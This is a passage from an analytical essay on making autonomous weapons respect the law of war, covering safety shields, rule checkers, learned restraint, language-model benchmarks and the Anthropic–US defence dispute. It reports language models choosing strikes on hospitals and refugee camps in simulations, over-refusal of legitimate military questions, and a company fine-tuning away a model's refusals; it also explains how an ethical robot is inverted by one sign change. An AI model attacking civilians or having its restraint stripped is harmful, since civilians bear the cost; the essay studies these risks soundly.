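In step 3, the algorithm also removes the states from which danger can no longer be avoided, so the shield can act before the danger is visible, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds while up to two litres a second flow in. The shield won't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

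### A no-fire zone

The same method works for a no-fire zone. Suppose a munition is tracking a truck on a road that leads to a hospital, and nothing may explode within a zone around the hospital. Divide the road into 20-metre cells and let *d* be the truck's distance from the zone in cells, where *d* = 0 means inside the zone and *d* = 1 means the first cell outside it. The truck can move at most one cell per second, which is 72 kilometres an hour. The munition's dive takes three seconds, follows the truck and cannot be aborted.

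The unsafe state is an impact with *d* = 0. The algorithm works backwards from there. One second before impact, a truck in the next cell could still drive into the zone, so that state has to go too, and so on:

| Seconds to impact | States the algorithm removes |
|---|---|
| 0 | *d* = 0 |
| 1 | *d* = 0 or 1 |
| 2 | *d* = 0 to 2 |
| 3 | *d* = 0 to 3 |

Ignoring fuel, the munition can always keep circling, so every circling state stays in *W*. The shield therefore blocks a dive if the truck is within three cells of the zone and allows it at four or more. A simpler checker that tested only whether the truck was in the zone at the moment of firing would approve a dive when the truck was one cell away from the zone.

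If the munition could break off its dive until one second before impact, the shield could be much less strict. It would allow the dive from any distance and intervene only if the truck was within two cells of the zone with two seconds left. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that the shields block an action only if, in the model, it could lead to a violation that nothing could then prevent.

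Now suppose the truck travels at 108 kilometres an hour and starts four cells from the zone. The shield allows the dive, the truck covers 90 metres in three seconds, and it is inside the zone when the munition hits. The shield behaved as its designers proved it would, but their model underestimated the truck's speed.

When the shield observes something that the model rules out, such as a truck jumping two cells in a second, the algorithm counts the game as won, because the shield only has to work in a world that fits the model. From then on, the shield permits every action. This convention is reasonable in a proof, but a weapon designer would need to add a rule that disarms the weapon when its model fails.

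A shield also does not teach restraint. If it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones during training, the policy may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues say that such a shield has to stay on after training. Removing it from a weapon could leave a policy with no restraint of its own.

Worst-case reasoning can also make a shield too strict to be useful, because it has to allow for almost anything a truck driver might do. Newer work, including *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), instead looks for guarantees about the probability of a violation. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which the next state depends partly on chance. For a weapon, somebody would have to decide what probability of hitting a hospital is acceptable and estimate the chances it depends on.

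### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers already use a related idea, runtime assurance, in flight control and spacecraft. The standard version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe one when the system gets close to danger. The safe controller only has to keep the system safe, even if it can't do the whole job.

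This approach suits weapons in one respect, because "stop attacking and return to a safe area" is a fairly simple fallback. The monitor is the difficult part. An aircraft's monitor can track altitude and speed, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the idea to keeping a vehicle out of restricted regions, which are similar to no-fire zones. A weapon's monitor would also have to detect that the people beside a truck are civilians.

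Some researchers now include perception in the design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the pairing of complex and simple components from control to perception. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a drone whose neural network turns visual input into symbols with probabilities. The drone's software uses these to reason about safety before landing. Keeping the uncertainty visible is better than treating every label as a fact, but the probabilities come from a trained network, so distribution shift can make them wrong.

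*GURU* (2026), which puts a rules engine between learned agents and validated algorithms, repeats a warning from the nuclear industry that a systematic software fault is present in every identical copy. If a force buys thousands of munitions with the same checker, any such fault will make them all repeat the same mistake in the same situation. The usual defence is to use different designs.

### The two premises

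The guarantees in this work all have roughly the same form. If the predicates are true of the world and the model is right, the system takes no forbidden action. In symbols:

(*P* ∧ *M*) → □¬*F*

*P* stands for true predicates, *M* for a correct model and *F* for a forbidden action, and □ means "always". For agents that must choose among bad options, "forbidden" means choosing a worse option when a better one is available. The proof establishes only the arrow, that if *P* and *M* hold, the agent never does *F*. Showing that *P* and *M* hold takes testing and knowledge of the place where the weapon will operate.

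How much trouble *P* causes depends on the predicate, and distance is fairly easy to handle. If the munition's estimate of the truck's position can be wrong by up to 20 metres, the designer can treat the truck as one cell closer than it appears and block dives from within four cells. The theorem then holds again as long as the error stays within 20 metres. The designer can state and test that limit, though an enemy who jams satellite navigation may push the error beyond it.

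The predicate "is surrendering" is different because no instrument measures whether a person has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. A classifier can look for raised hands or a white flag, but then the theorem covers only those signs, and a man with a broken arm may surrender without either. The designer cannot add the equivalent of a 20-metre margin, because nobody knows how far a classifier score of 0.8 is from a real surrender. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction in cloud computing, where shields usually enforce formal constraints on a system's state while judgements about meaning remain probabilistic.

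Rules for military systems rely heavily on the harder kind of predicate. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) uses written rules of engagement to constrain a language model that helps run a checkpoint. One rule forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Another requires the system to fall back on defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. A proof that software follows these rules would be useful, but it would have to take "hostile intent is confirmed" as an input, and a driver who speeds up out of fear can look very much like an attacker. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same objection to Arkin's governor, using the example of fighters who wear no uniform.

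In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Dennis and Fisher propose separating an "ethical arbiter", which applies the rules, from a set of "evidential reasoners", which supply its facts, so that engineers can verify the arbiter on its own. This is good engineering, and it makes clear that the proof covers only the arbiter. In a weapon, most of the risk to civilians probably comes from the evidential reasoners.

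*M* is also less reliable in war than in most of the places where engineers use these methods. The size of a pipe limits how fast water can enter a tank, but no similar limit applies to what an enemy can do, and an enemy has every reason to look for behaviour that the designers left out of *M*.

### Minimally-just AI

One response is to give the software a narrower task. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue for "minimally-just" AI (MinAI). People choose the target as usual, and the weapon carries a simple, hard-coded suppressor that aborts the strike if it unexpectedly recognises a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. The suppressor does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage or decide what is permissible. Galliott and Scholz place Arkin's governor at the opposite, "maximally-just" end and think its more complex reasoning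 leaves more room for fatal errors.

Rule checkers could meet a real need. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which forces trying to follow the law caused civilian casualties. Human error caused the vast majority, with people missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for combatants. In 2015 US forces hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, and the Saudi-led coalition hit several hospitals in Yemen. These hospitals had reported their locations, were on no-strike lists and displayed a red crescent sign. Location is a predicate that a weapon can measure, so a bomb that carried the no-strike list and checked its own aim point against it might have prevented some of those strikes.

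Symbols are less dependable. Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured marking may not stand out to an infrared sensor, that dust, cloud and darkness can hide it, and that medical staff sometimes work in tents or borrowed buildings. They propose a trusted network through which protected sites could be identified digitally, so the weapon would not have to recognise a painted cross.

MinAI also has the drawback of attacking by default. Arkin's governor holds fire if its sensors detect nothing useful, whereas a MinAI weapon strikes unless it recognises something protected, so a missed red cross means an attack. That is acceptable if people have already checked the target carefully and the suppressor is an extra safeguard. MinAI would be a poor choice as the only restraint on a weapon that finds its own targets. Many MinAI weapons would not count as autonomous under the definition of September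 2026, because people have already picked the target.

Galliott and Scholz expect some fighters to hide behind false red crosses. They would therefore have the weapon react only to *unexpected* symbols, so planners who have found a fake can tell the weapon to ignore it. This helps against cheating, but a planner who mistakes a real hospital for a fake one can switch off its protection in the same way.

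### Reversing an ethical layer

A proof also applies only to the version of the software that somebody checked. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a small change can make an ethical robot harmful. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which played a human walking towards one of two buttons. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty. The second robot had information about which was which and a consequence engine that predicted, about once a second, the result of each of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button.

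The engine gave each predicted outcome a score for the human, *q*ₕ, and a score for the robot, *q*ₑ. Each score was higher the further that player ended up from the wrong button. The robot then chose the action with the highest total value, *q*. One line of code set that value:

- Ethical robot: *q* = *q*ₕ
- Competitive robot: *q* = *q*ₑ
- Aggressive robot: *q* = −*q*ₕ

The ethical robot pointed to the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one, while the competitive robot tried to get the reward for itself. Adding a minus sign made the robot point the human towards the wrong button, or do nothing if the human was already going there. All the code that predicted what the human would do stayed the same. The experiment was a laboratory game with a handful of recorded runs, but the result doesn't depend on statistics because the arithmetic guarantees most of it.

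A weapon that can recognise hospitals in order to spare them could use the same ability to find them. Arkin's governor would be somewhat harder to misuse in this way, because somebody who reversed its hospital rule would still need a controller that proposed attacks on hospitals. But deleting the rule would remove the protection.

Model checking would catch the minus sign if somebody ran it again on the altered code, but the people who control the weapon decide whether to repeat the check. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making a robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and shutting it down if authentication fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer, and they conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation.

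### Orders as code

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a much more elaborate scheme of this kind, an Autonomy Under Law Architecture for all kinds of AI agents, and includes a section on defence. A force would register each autonomous system, including the exact state of its model, and turn its rules of engagement and mission plans into machine-readable clauses. Each clause in a mission plan pairs a paragraph of the written order with a fixed rule. A component called the legal interlock applies the clauses before the system acts, and in a physical system a dedicated chip enforces them.

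The clauses are loaded onto the weapon before launch, so they still work if it loses its link. They set the mission's area, period and classes of target, and the weapon's authority lapses at those limits. For some kinds of attack, several officers would all have to give approval through their interlocks. If the model changes through unauthorised learning, the system can lose its authority to act.

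This design addresses whether the weapon still runs the software that somebody reviewed, which proofs leave open. It does much less to ensure that the predicates are true. The interlock would refuse targeting data if the data's source or digital fingerprint failed a check. That can show that nobody has altered an image since it was registered, but an authentic image of a crane lorry can still be labelled "rocket launcher". The limits on area and time are easy to measure, but the limit on target classes depends on the classifier.

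The architecture is still a design. Blycha and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional search-and-rescue drone with four clauses on board. They list a formal specification and empirical validation among the open questions, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

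## How restraint can be learned in training

Training changes a weapon's policy so that it proposes fewer unlawful attacks, whereas a rule checker blocks some of the actions the policy proposes without changing the policy. The result of training is learned restraint, a disposition encoded in the model's parameters not to attack protected people or objects. Engineers can produce it in several ways, each with a different source for its standard of lawfulness.

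### Points, examples, judgements and refusals

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the results. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. To teach restraint, engineers subtract points for wrongful attacks. The policy becomes less likely to attack the kinds of object for which it lost points in the simulator, but it never receives a rule such as "do not attack ambulances". The engineers who label the simulated ambulances therefore set the standard for which attacks count as wrongful.

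Imitation learning uses examples instead of points. Engineers collect situations in which people decided whether to attack, and train the policy to make the same decisions. The records will include mistakes and crimes, so lawyers would have to remove the unlawful decisions first, and they would disagree about some of them. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) describes American "signature strikes", in which the attackers do not know who their targets are and rely on patterns of behaviour they associate with militants. A policy trained on those decisions would learn the patterns, whether or not the people who fitted them were lawful targets.

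A third method uses feedback. People compare pairs of proposed actions and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This extends a limited number of human judgements to a very large number of cases. In one variant, a model makes the comparisons instead of people, using a list of written principles. The AI company Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI.

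Training on written principles combines readable rules with learned application. Anyone can read the principle "do not attack anyone who is clearly trying to surrender", and a military lawyer can object to its wording, just as with a governor's rule. But the principle is used only during training. When the weapon later detects a man running towards it with one arm raised, no component checks whether the principle applies. The weapon's response depends on parameters shaped by thousands of earlier comparisons.

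Developers also train language models to refuse, using examples of requests the models should decline. This restraint depends mainly on what the user asks for. A model that refuses to plan an attack on a hospital may still produce a plan that destroys a hospital when asked to capture a town.

### The threshold inside a penalty

Suppose a correct engagement earns 10 points, a wrongful one costs 100, and holding fire earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that the target is lawful, firing earns on average:

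10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100

The expected reward from firing is positive when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than 100/110, or about 91 per cent. A system that maximises its reward therefore fires whenever *p* is above that threshold. With a reward *R* for being right and a penalty *C* for being wrong, the threshold is *C*/(*R* + *C*).

The penalty thus sets an implicit confidence threshold, here 91 per cent. It also means that ten correct engagements make up for one wrongful attack. A penalty of 1,000 raises the threshold to 99 per cent, but no finite penalty raises it to 100. Staff can read a governor's threshold and change it before a mission, whereas the learned threshold is not written down and changing it means training the policy again.

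Other settings also change the threshold. If the engineers deduct 5 points each time a real target escapes, the threshold falls to 100/115, or 87 per cent. Delaying the penalty also lowers it, because reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later points. If each time step reduces their value by 5 per cent, and the simulator registers civilian deaths 20 steps after the attack, the penalty of 100 counts for only 36. Without the deduction for escapes, the threshold is then about 78 per cent.

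The simulator's mix of targets has an even larger effect. In the earlier example of ten rocket launchers among a thousand civilian lorries, only about half the vehicles that the classifier labelled "launcher" really were launchers. Firing at a vehicle with that label would lose about 45 points on average, so a policy trained on that mix, with only the label to go on, would learn to hold fire. If the simulator held equal numbers of launchers and lorries, the label would be right 99 per cent of the time, and the policy would learn to fire, even with the same classifier and penalty. A lawyer reviewing the penalty would therefore also need to know the mix of targets in the simulator to judge what the policy would learn.

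### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the points and gives it a separate limit, *d*:

maximise average reward, subject to average harm ≤ *d*

During training, the algorithm typically applies a penalty, λ, to each unit of harm. It raises λ when average harm is over the limit and lowers it when average harm is below the limit. The algorithm finds the size of the penalty, so commanders and lawyers can discuss a limit such as "at most 20 wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions", which is easier than discussing points.

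Because the limit applies only to the average, the policy with the highest reward may choose at random which doubtful targets to attack. Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 missions the target is certainly lawful, while in the other 200 the chance that it is lawful is only 80 per cent and nothing distinguishes one case from another. Attacking in all 200 would cause about 40 wrongful attacks, more than the limit allows. The policy with the highest reward therefore attacks in 100 of them, chosen at random, and causes about 20.

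That policy meets its limit exactly, but each of those 100 attacks had a one-in-five chance of hitting civilians. Because attacks earn points, training led the policy to use the allowance for error left by the easy missions to attack in the doubtful ones. The law of armed conflict has no such allowance, since the duty to verify a target applies to each attack, however many earlier attacks were lawful. If a correct engagement earns 10 points, λ settles at 40 in this example, which gives a threshold of 80 per cent, well below the 91 per cent that the explicit penalty produced.

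Engineers could instead limit the risk in each attack, for example to a 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian. This protects people much better, but the protection depends on how accurately the weapon estimates the risk. The limit is again a confidence threshold, which is simple enough for a governor to enforce.

### The argument from virtue

The case for learning starts from the premise that lawful judgement depends on context. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a shepherd guarding his animals, or a soldier who is surrendering but has not yet put the rifle down. How much context matters depends on the weapon, as the philosopher Don Howard points out in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. Britain's Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, only needs to distinguish categories of vehicle, such as battle tanks and passenger vehicles, within a set area. An autonomous sentry at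 a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions. The premise is therefore strongest for weapons that would operate among civilians.

The next premise is that nobody can list all the relevant context in advance. A rule about rifles needs exceptions, and those exceptions need their own exceptions. Howard defends Arkin's general case for ethical robots but considers this a good objection to relying on rules alone. An incomplete list is still useful, though. Under Arkin's design, the weapon holds fire when no obligation covers a situation, so the dangerous gaps are those in the prohibitions. Gaps in the obligations can make the army miss a lawful attack, but they do civilians no harm.

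The last premise is that examples can convey what a list leaves out. Howard draws on virtue ethics, which puts good character and practised habits ahead of rules. He wants to supplement Arkin's rules with a neural network trained to acquire habits of moral response much as children do. This premise is the weakest, because any set of examples fits many different rules. If every surrendering soldier in the training data waves a white flag, the network may learn to spare only people with flags. Parents can ask a child why she did something and correct her reason as well as the act, but this is much harder with a network.

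Arkin objects that a neural network is a black box, which cannot reconstruct the reasons for its choices and whose operator cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that they rationalise their choices after the fact. He asks why we should demand more of robots, and expects research on explainable AI to supply similar justifications. His reply is fair on justification but poor on prediction, because an unpredictable soldier is one person, whose comrades or officers may stop him, while an army could load the same bad habit into thousands of munitions.

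Other critics object that there is no agreed morality to teach. Howard welcomes moral diversity among robots in general but thinks weapons are a special case, because most states accept the existing law of war. That answers the objection reasonably well. But if what states agree on is a written treaty, their agreement is at least as good a reason to use a rule checker as a trained network, and the remaining disagreements are about how to apply the text.

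Bellaby raises a more serious difficulty. Like Matthias, he thinks machine learning leaves people unable to control or predict what the weapon does, but he still holds them fully responsible. A machine that could truly reflect on its orders and reject them might bear responsibility itself, but he thinks it would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon. Howard's proposal for a "plastic" moral capacity, meaning one that can change, runs into the same difficulty. A weapon whose habits are fixed before deployment cannot learn from experience in the field, but if its habits keep changing, it is no longer the weapon its reviewers approved by the time it fires.

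### Language models and the law of war

Some of the best public evidence on whether training can instil respect for the law of war comes from experiments with language models. The models read descriptions of a situation and answered in text, and none was connected to a weapon.

Language models usually refuse requests that are openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as advice on targeting civilians or using banned weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused over 98 per cent. One of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave an explanation in 80 per cent of cases.

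The same GPT-4o behaved differently when nobody asked it to break the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air conflict among six fictional countries, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries. Each country chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, from a menu of 30 ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

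| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

The expected harm also grew as the conflict went on. The average strike on a civilian or dual-use target was estimated to cause 16.5 civilian casualties in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. These figures are rough, since Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed value averaged from three historical attacks. The menu also offered the models unlawful options, which a real planning system need not do. Strikes on civilian targets were rare relative to the number of choices, which was as high as 252 per run. Still, the labels clearly identified targets such as refugee camps. The models' restraint worked against a blunt request but partly failed over a long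 sequence of moves and countermoves.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. The model acts as a commander and drafts a plan. Experts in military law wrote checklists for each legal principle, and three language models used these to judge the plans. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans respected:

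| Model | Compliance with the law of war (%) | Scenarios refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The six big models scored far above the three small ones, which often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the hospitals were protected. The differences among the leading models mean less, because all three judges were also among the models tested, and they agreed with human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time on a sample of 27 scenarios.

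Across the whole table, models that refuse more tend to comply more, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that refusal is "completely decoupled" from compliance. Among the best models, however, refusal is a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied slightly less. Refusals also depended on where a scenario was set. The three closed commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was similar. These refusals seem to reflect sensitivity to a topic more than a judgement about law.

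Most violations occurred because the model failed to identify a constraint. Models that mentioned the relevant rule usually followed it. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest instructing the model to list three legal constraints before it recommends a plan.

Li and colleagues' results for small models matter most for weapons, because a munition has little room for computers and may have no link to a larger computer. Engineers often fit a model onto a small chip by storing each parameter with fewer bits. When Llama 3.2 3B was reduced from 16 bits to 4, its compliance score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Its tactical score fell proportionally less, from 0.17 to 0.10. The compressed model still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision, over the 5-second limit for tactical decisions. Learned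 restraint therefore has to be measured again after each compression, unlike a governor's written prohibition, which stays the same on a cheaper chip.

### Training military models to refuse less

Armed forces also have reasons to dislike refusals. EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military, asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how 31 public models and three military ones responded. Refusal rates were as high as 98.2 per cent. DeepSeek R1, the public model that answered most often, answered only two-thirds of the questions.

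The veterans chose questions likely to be refused, so these rates overstate how often a soldier would be refused in ordinary use. But the questions were legitimate, and soldiers may need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. A model that refuses such questions avoids the subject of violence without protecting any civilian.

The company then modified one of its own military models, and the share of questions it answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to reach zero refusals. This would be compatible with the law if people or a separate module reliably stopped unlawful orders. However, the benchmark consists of legitimate questions, so it cannot show whether a model that has stopped refusing them would still refuse to help kill prisoners. The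 experiment does show that whoever holds a model's parameters can remove much of its trained refusal with little loss of other abilities, so a supplier that relies on refusal to keep its model out of unlawful attacks depends on the customer not to remove it.

### What a contract restrains

A supplier can also restrict its model by contract, and in 2026 such a restriction led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude. Training makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions. Technical safeguards monitor its use and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do.

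National security agencies use a separate version, Claude Gov. Its monitoring software records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the defence department banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the court called it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. After delivery, the company cannot view the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

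If the department had put Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon, the contract would have given Anthropic grounds to complain but would not have stopped the weapon from firing. Only the model's training, or another module on the weapon, could have done that. Deleting the clause would not have changed the model's parameters. In a 2025 incident, the restraint came from the model rather than a contract. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work.

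The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He refused to supply a model for them because current systems were "simply not reliable enough" and the necessary guardrails did not exist. Amodei was a party to the negotiation, but later test results support his assessment. Anthropic's model scored highest in the experiment by Li and colleagues and still failed to respect 8 per cent of the legal constraints.

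On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. In California, the US District Court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under one procurement statute was illegal.

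In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different statute, in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal "to contractually authorize" the two uses. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court rejected Anthropic's challenge on 25 September, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was within the secretary's responsibility.

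Some of the judges' concerns applied to learned behaviour in general. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so changing supplier would not remove the problem.

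Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the defense supply risk ban, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

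## Whether distinction can be written as rules

An ethical governor needs a rule stating whom and what the weapon may attack. A trained model needs examples that somebody has already labelled lawful or unlawful. In both designs, people have to spell out the duty of distinction before the weapon flies, and how well they can do so depends on the kind of target:

| Target | Predicates a rule needs | Can a sensor supply them? | Do they depend on intention? |
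|---|---|---|---|
| Object that is military by nature, such as a tank | It is a tank, it is the enemy's, it still works | Mostly | No |
| Object that is military by location, purpose or use, such as a bus carrying troops | It helps the enemy now or soon will, and destroying it brings a definite advantage | Rarely, without outside intelligence | Yes, for purpose |
| Combatant in uniform | The uniform is the enemy's, the wearer is not a medic or chaplain and is not out of the fight | Partly, at close range | No, for status |
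| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | The act does enough harm, causes it directly and is linked to the conflict | Only for open acts such as shooting | Usually |
| Person who is surrendering or wounded (never a lawful target) | The person has clearly shown an intention to surrender, or cannot fight back | Unreliably | Yes, for surrender |

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published test cases for these judgements. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) describe fictional operations by a state called Alpha, which first fights a neighbouring state, Beta, and later an insurgent organisation, the Delta Armed Group. Each scenario has a mission, several possible roles for an autonomous weapon, conditions that may change, and a list of legal questions, which are deliberately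 left unanswered.

### Tanks, trucks and buses

Tanks, missiles, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature. Sensors can measure their shape, heat or sound, and identifying them doesn't require knowing what their crews intend. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons, updated in March 2026, gives the example of a weapon that reacts to an enemy submarine's signature and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. The status of these targets is also stable, so a tank that is a military objective at launch will still be one two hours later.

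A rule for tanks needs some exceptions. A burnt-out tank offers no military advantage, so attacking it is unlawful. Several armies build ambulances on the same hull as their armoured troop carriers, so a weapon that recognises the hull must also check for the red cross. But engineers can list most of these exceptions in advance, and a sensor can in principle detect them.

The status of a bus depends on what people are doing with it. While it carries soldiers to the front, it is a military objective by use. After they get off, it becomes a civilian object again, though its shape and heat signature are the same. A hill can be an objective because of its location, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it. The bridge's status depends on the enemy's plans, and the ICRC thinks the clues to such plans are too varied and context-dependent to fit a standard target profile.

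In one UNIDIR scenario, a convoy mixes vehicles that are easy and hard to identify as military targets. Alpha wants to destroy Beta's supplies at a canal bridge before they reach a more populated area. The convoy has two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha does not know which one. Civilians are driving on the same road, and Alpha keeps losing sight of the convoy.

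A rule about shape would cover the armoured vehicles. For the commercial truck, the governor needs the predicate "this vehicle is carrying munitions", and a camera can't show what is under a tarpaulin. The best substitute is probably the truck's history: somebody saw the munitions go in, surveillance has followed the truck without a break, and nobody has unloaded it. This rule is easy to write because each condition has a yes-or-no answer, but it stops working as soon as trees hide the truck. It also requires people to pick out one particular truck, and a weapon sent after that truck would not count as autonomous under the definition of September 2026.

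### Soldiers in uniform

The law allows attacks on enemy combatants because of their status, whatever they are doing. A rule for attacking them can therefore ignore their intentions unless they are surrendering. A system with a good camera can often recognise a uniform at close range, but an infrared sensor may not show its colour or pattern, and some civilians wear army surplus.

Rules of engagement can require a harder judgement than the law does. In a UNIDIR scenario about protecting a supply road, Alpha may attack only positively identified Beta forces that pose an immediate threat to the route. Beta infantry are gathering near a bend, among civilian cars and in poor visibility. Their uniforms can identify them as Beta, but whether they pose an immediate threat depends on what they are about to do. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what parameters a weapon would use to measure this. A designer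 might choose distance from the road and direction of movement, but soldiers retreating across the road could then score the same as soldiers preparing an ambush. A stricter order protects more people if a good officer applies it, but it gives a machine another condition that its sensors cannot check.

### Three tests for direct participation

In many wars, some of the people fighting wear no uniform. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in hostilities, but the Protocol doesn't define the phrase. The ICRC published guidance on it in 2009. An act must pass three tests, which the ICRC also sets out in its online casebook:

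1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that are protected from direct attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The harm is likely to result directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. **Link to the conflict,** or "belligerent nexus". The purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

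The guidance treats people whose continuing function in an armed group is to fight separately. They are lawful targets between attacks as well.

Lawyers dispute how narrow the tests should be. According to Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities*, an act directly causes harm only if it does so in one step, for example as part of a specific operation. On this view, harm in unspecified future operations does not count, so a man who assembles roadside bombs for others to plant some day keeps his protection. Critics, including the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, consider this too restrictive. They also object to the "revolving door", in which a farmer who fights every night regains his protection every morning.

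The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual considers the circumstances together instead of using the three tests as a checklist, a contrast Krebsbach (2017) draws in *Totality of the Circumstances*. Three conditions that must all be true are easy to write as a rule in a governor. Weighing the circumstances together is closer to what a trained classifier does, but the classifier's weights would come from its training data, and no lawyer would have approved them.

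### A lookout with a phone

Some direct participation is easy to recognise. In one UNIDIR scenario, a sniper fires at an Alpha patrol from a civilian building. Shooting at soldiers in a war plainly passes all three tests, and microphones can help locate the shot. But the sniper moves between positions, so a weapon that attacks the window instead of the person may kill a resident who has come to see what happened.

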